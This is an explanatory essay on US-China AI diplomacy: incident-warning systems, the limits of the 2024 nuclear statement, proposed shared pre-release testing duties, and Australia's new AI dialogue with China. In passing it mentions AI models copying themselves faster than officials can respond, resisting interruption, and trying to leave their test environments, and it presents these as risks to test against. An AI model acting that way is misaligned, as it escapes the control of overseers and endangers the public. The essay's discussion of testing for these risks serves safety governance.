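The United States and China have promised to build a system for warning each other when an AI model causes trouble, but they have no written agreement on limits for AI development. Giving warnings requires very little of either government, since each can still let its companies train any model they like. A shared limit would require both governments to stop something in advance, such as the release of a model that fails an agreed test. The 2024 nuclear statement restricts only the use of AI in the decision to use nuclear weapons, which leaders were already reserving for themselves.

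Warnings still reduce the chance that one government mistakes an accident for an attack, a danger that exists with today's AI agents. They help much less with a model that can copy itself faster than officials can call each other, or one that helps someone make a pathogen, because the harm may be irreversible by the time there is an incident to report.

Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Governments can take smaller steps towards limits without one. If they agreed which events count as a serious loss of control, as Yuyuan Tantian suggested, they would share a description of what developers must prevent. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would begin by discussing how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. This approach suits Trump, who rejects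 global rules, and Beijing, which wants each country to regulate in its own way.

Abiri proposes a more demanding subject for agreement, the steps developers must take before they release a system. Each government could write the same duty into its own law, such as testing whether people can interrupt an agent and whether it tries to leave its test environment. Neither would have to sign a treaty or admit an inspector. But each would have to trust the other to enforce its rule, and a government that feared falling behind would be tempted to enforce its own loosely. Cheating would be somewhat easier to spot if the two sides exchanged testing methods, as Bessent said he expected, because each would know what a proper test looks like.

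Other countries are making their own arrangements with China on AI. On a visit to China after the Shenzhen summit, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, agreed with Premier Li Qiang to set up a dialogue on AI safety, governance and applications, according to United Daily News' *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制* (2026). Australia has no frontier developer to restrain, but an American company's model has already entered one of its government systems, so it needs direct contact with both the American and Chinese governments.
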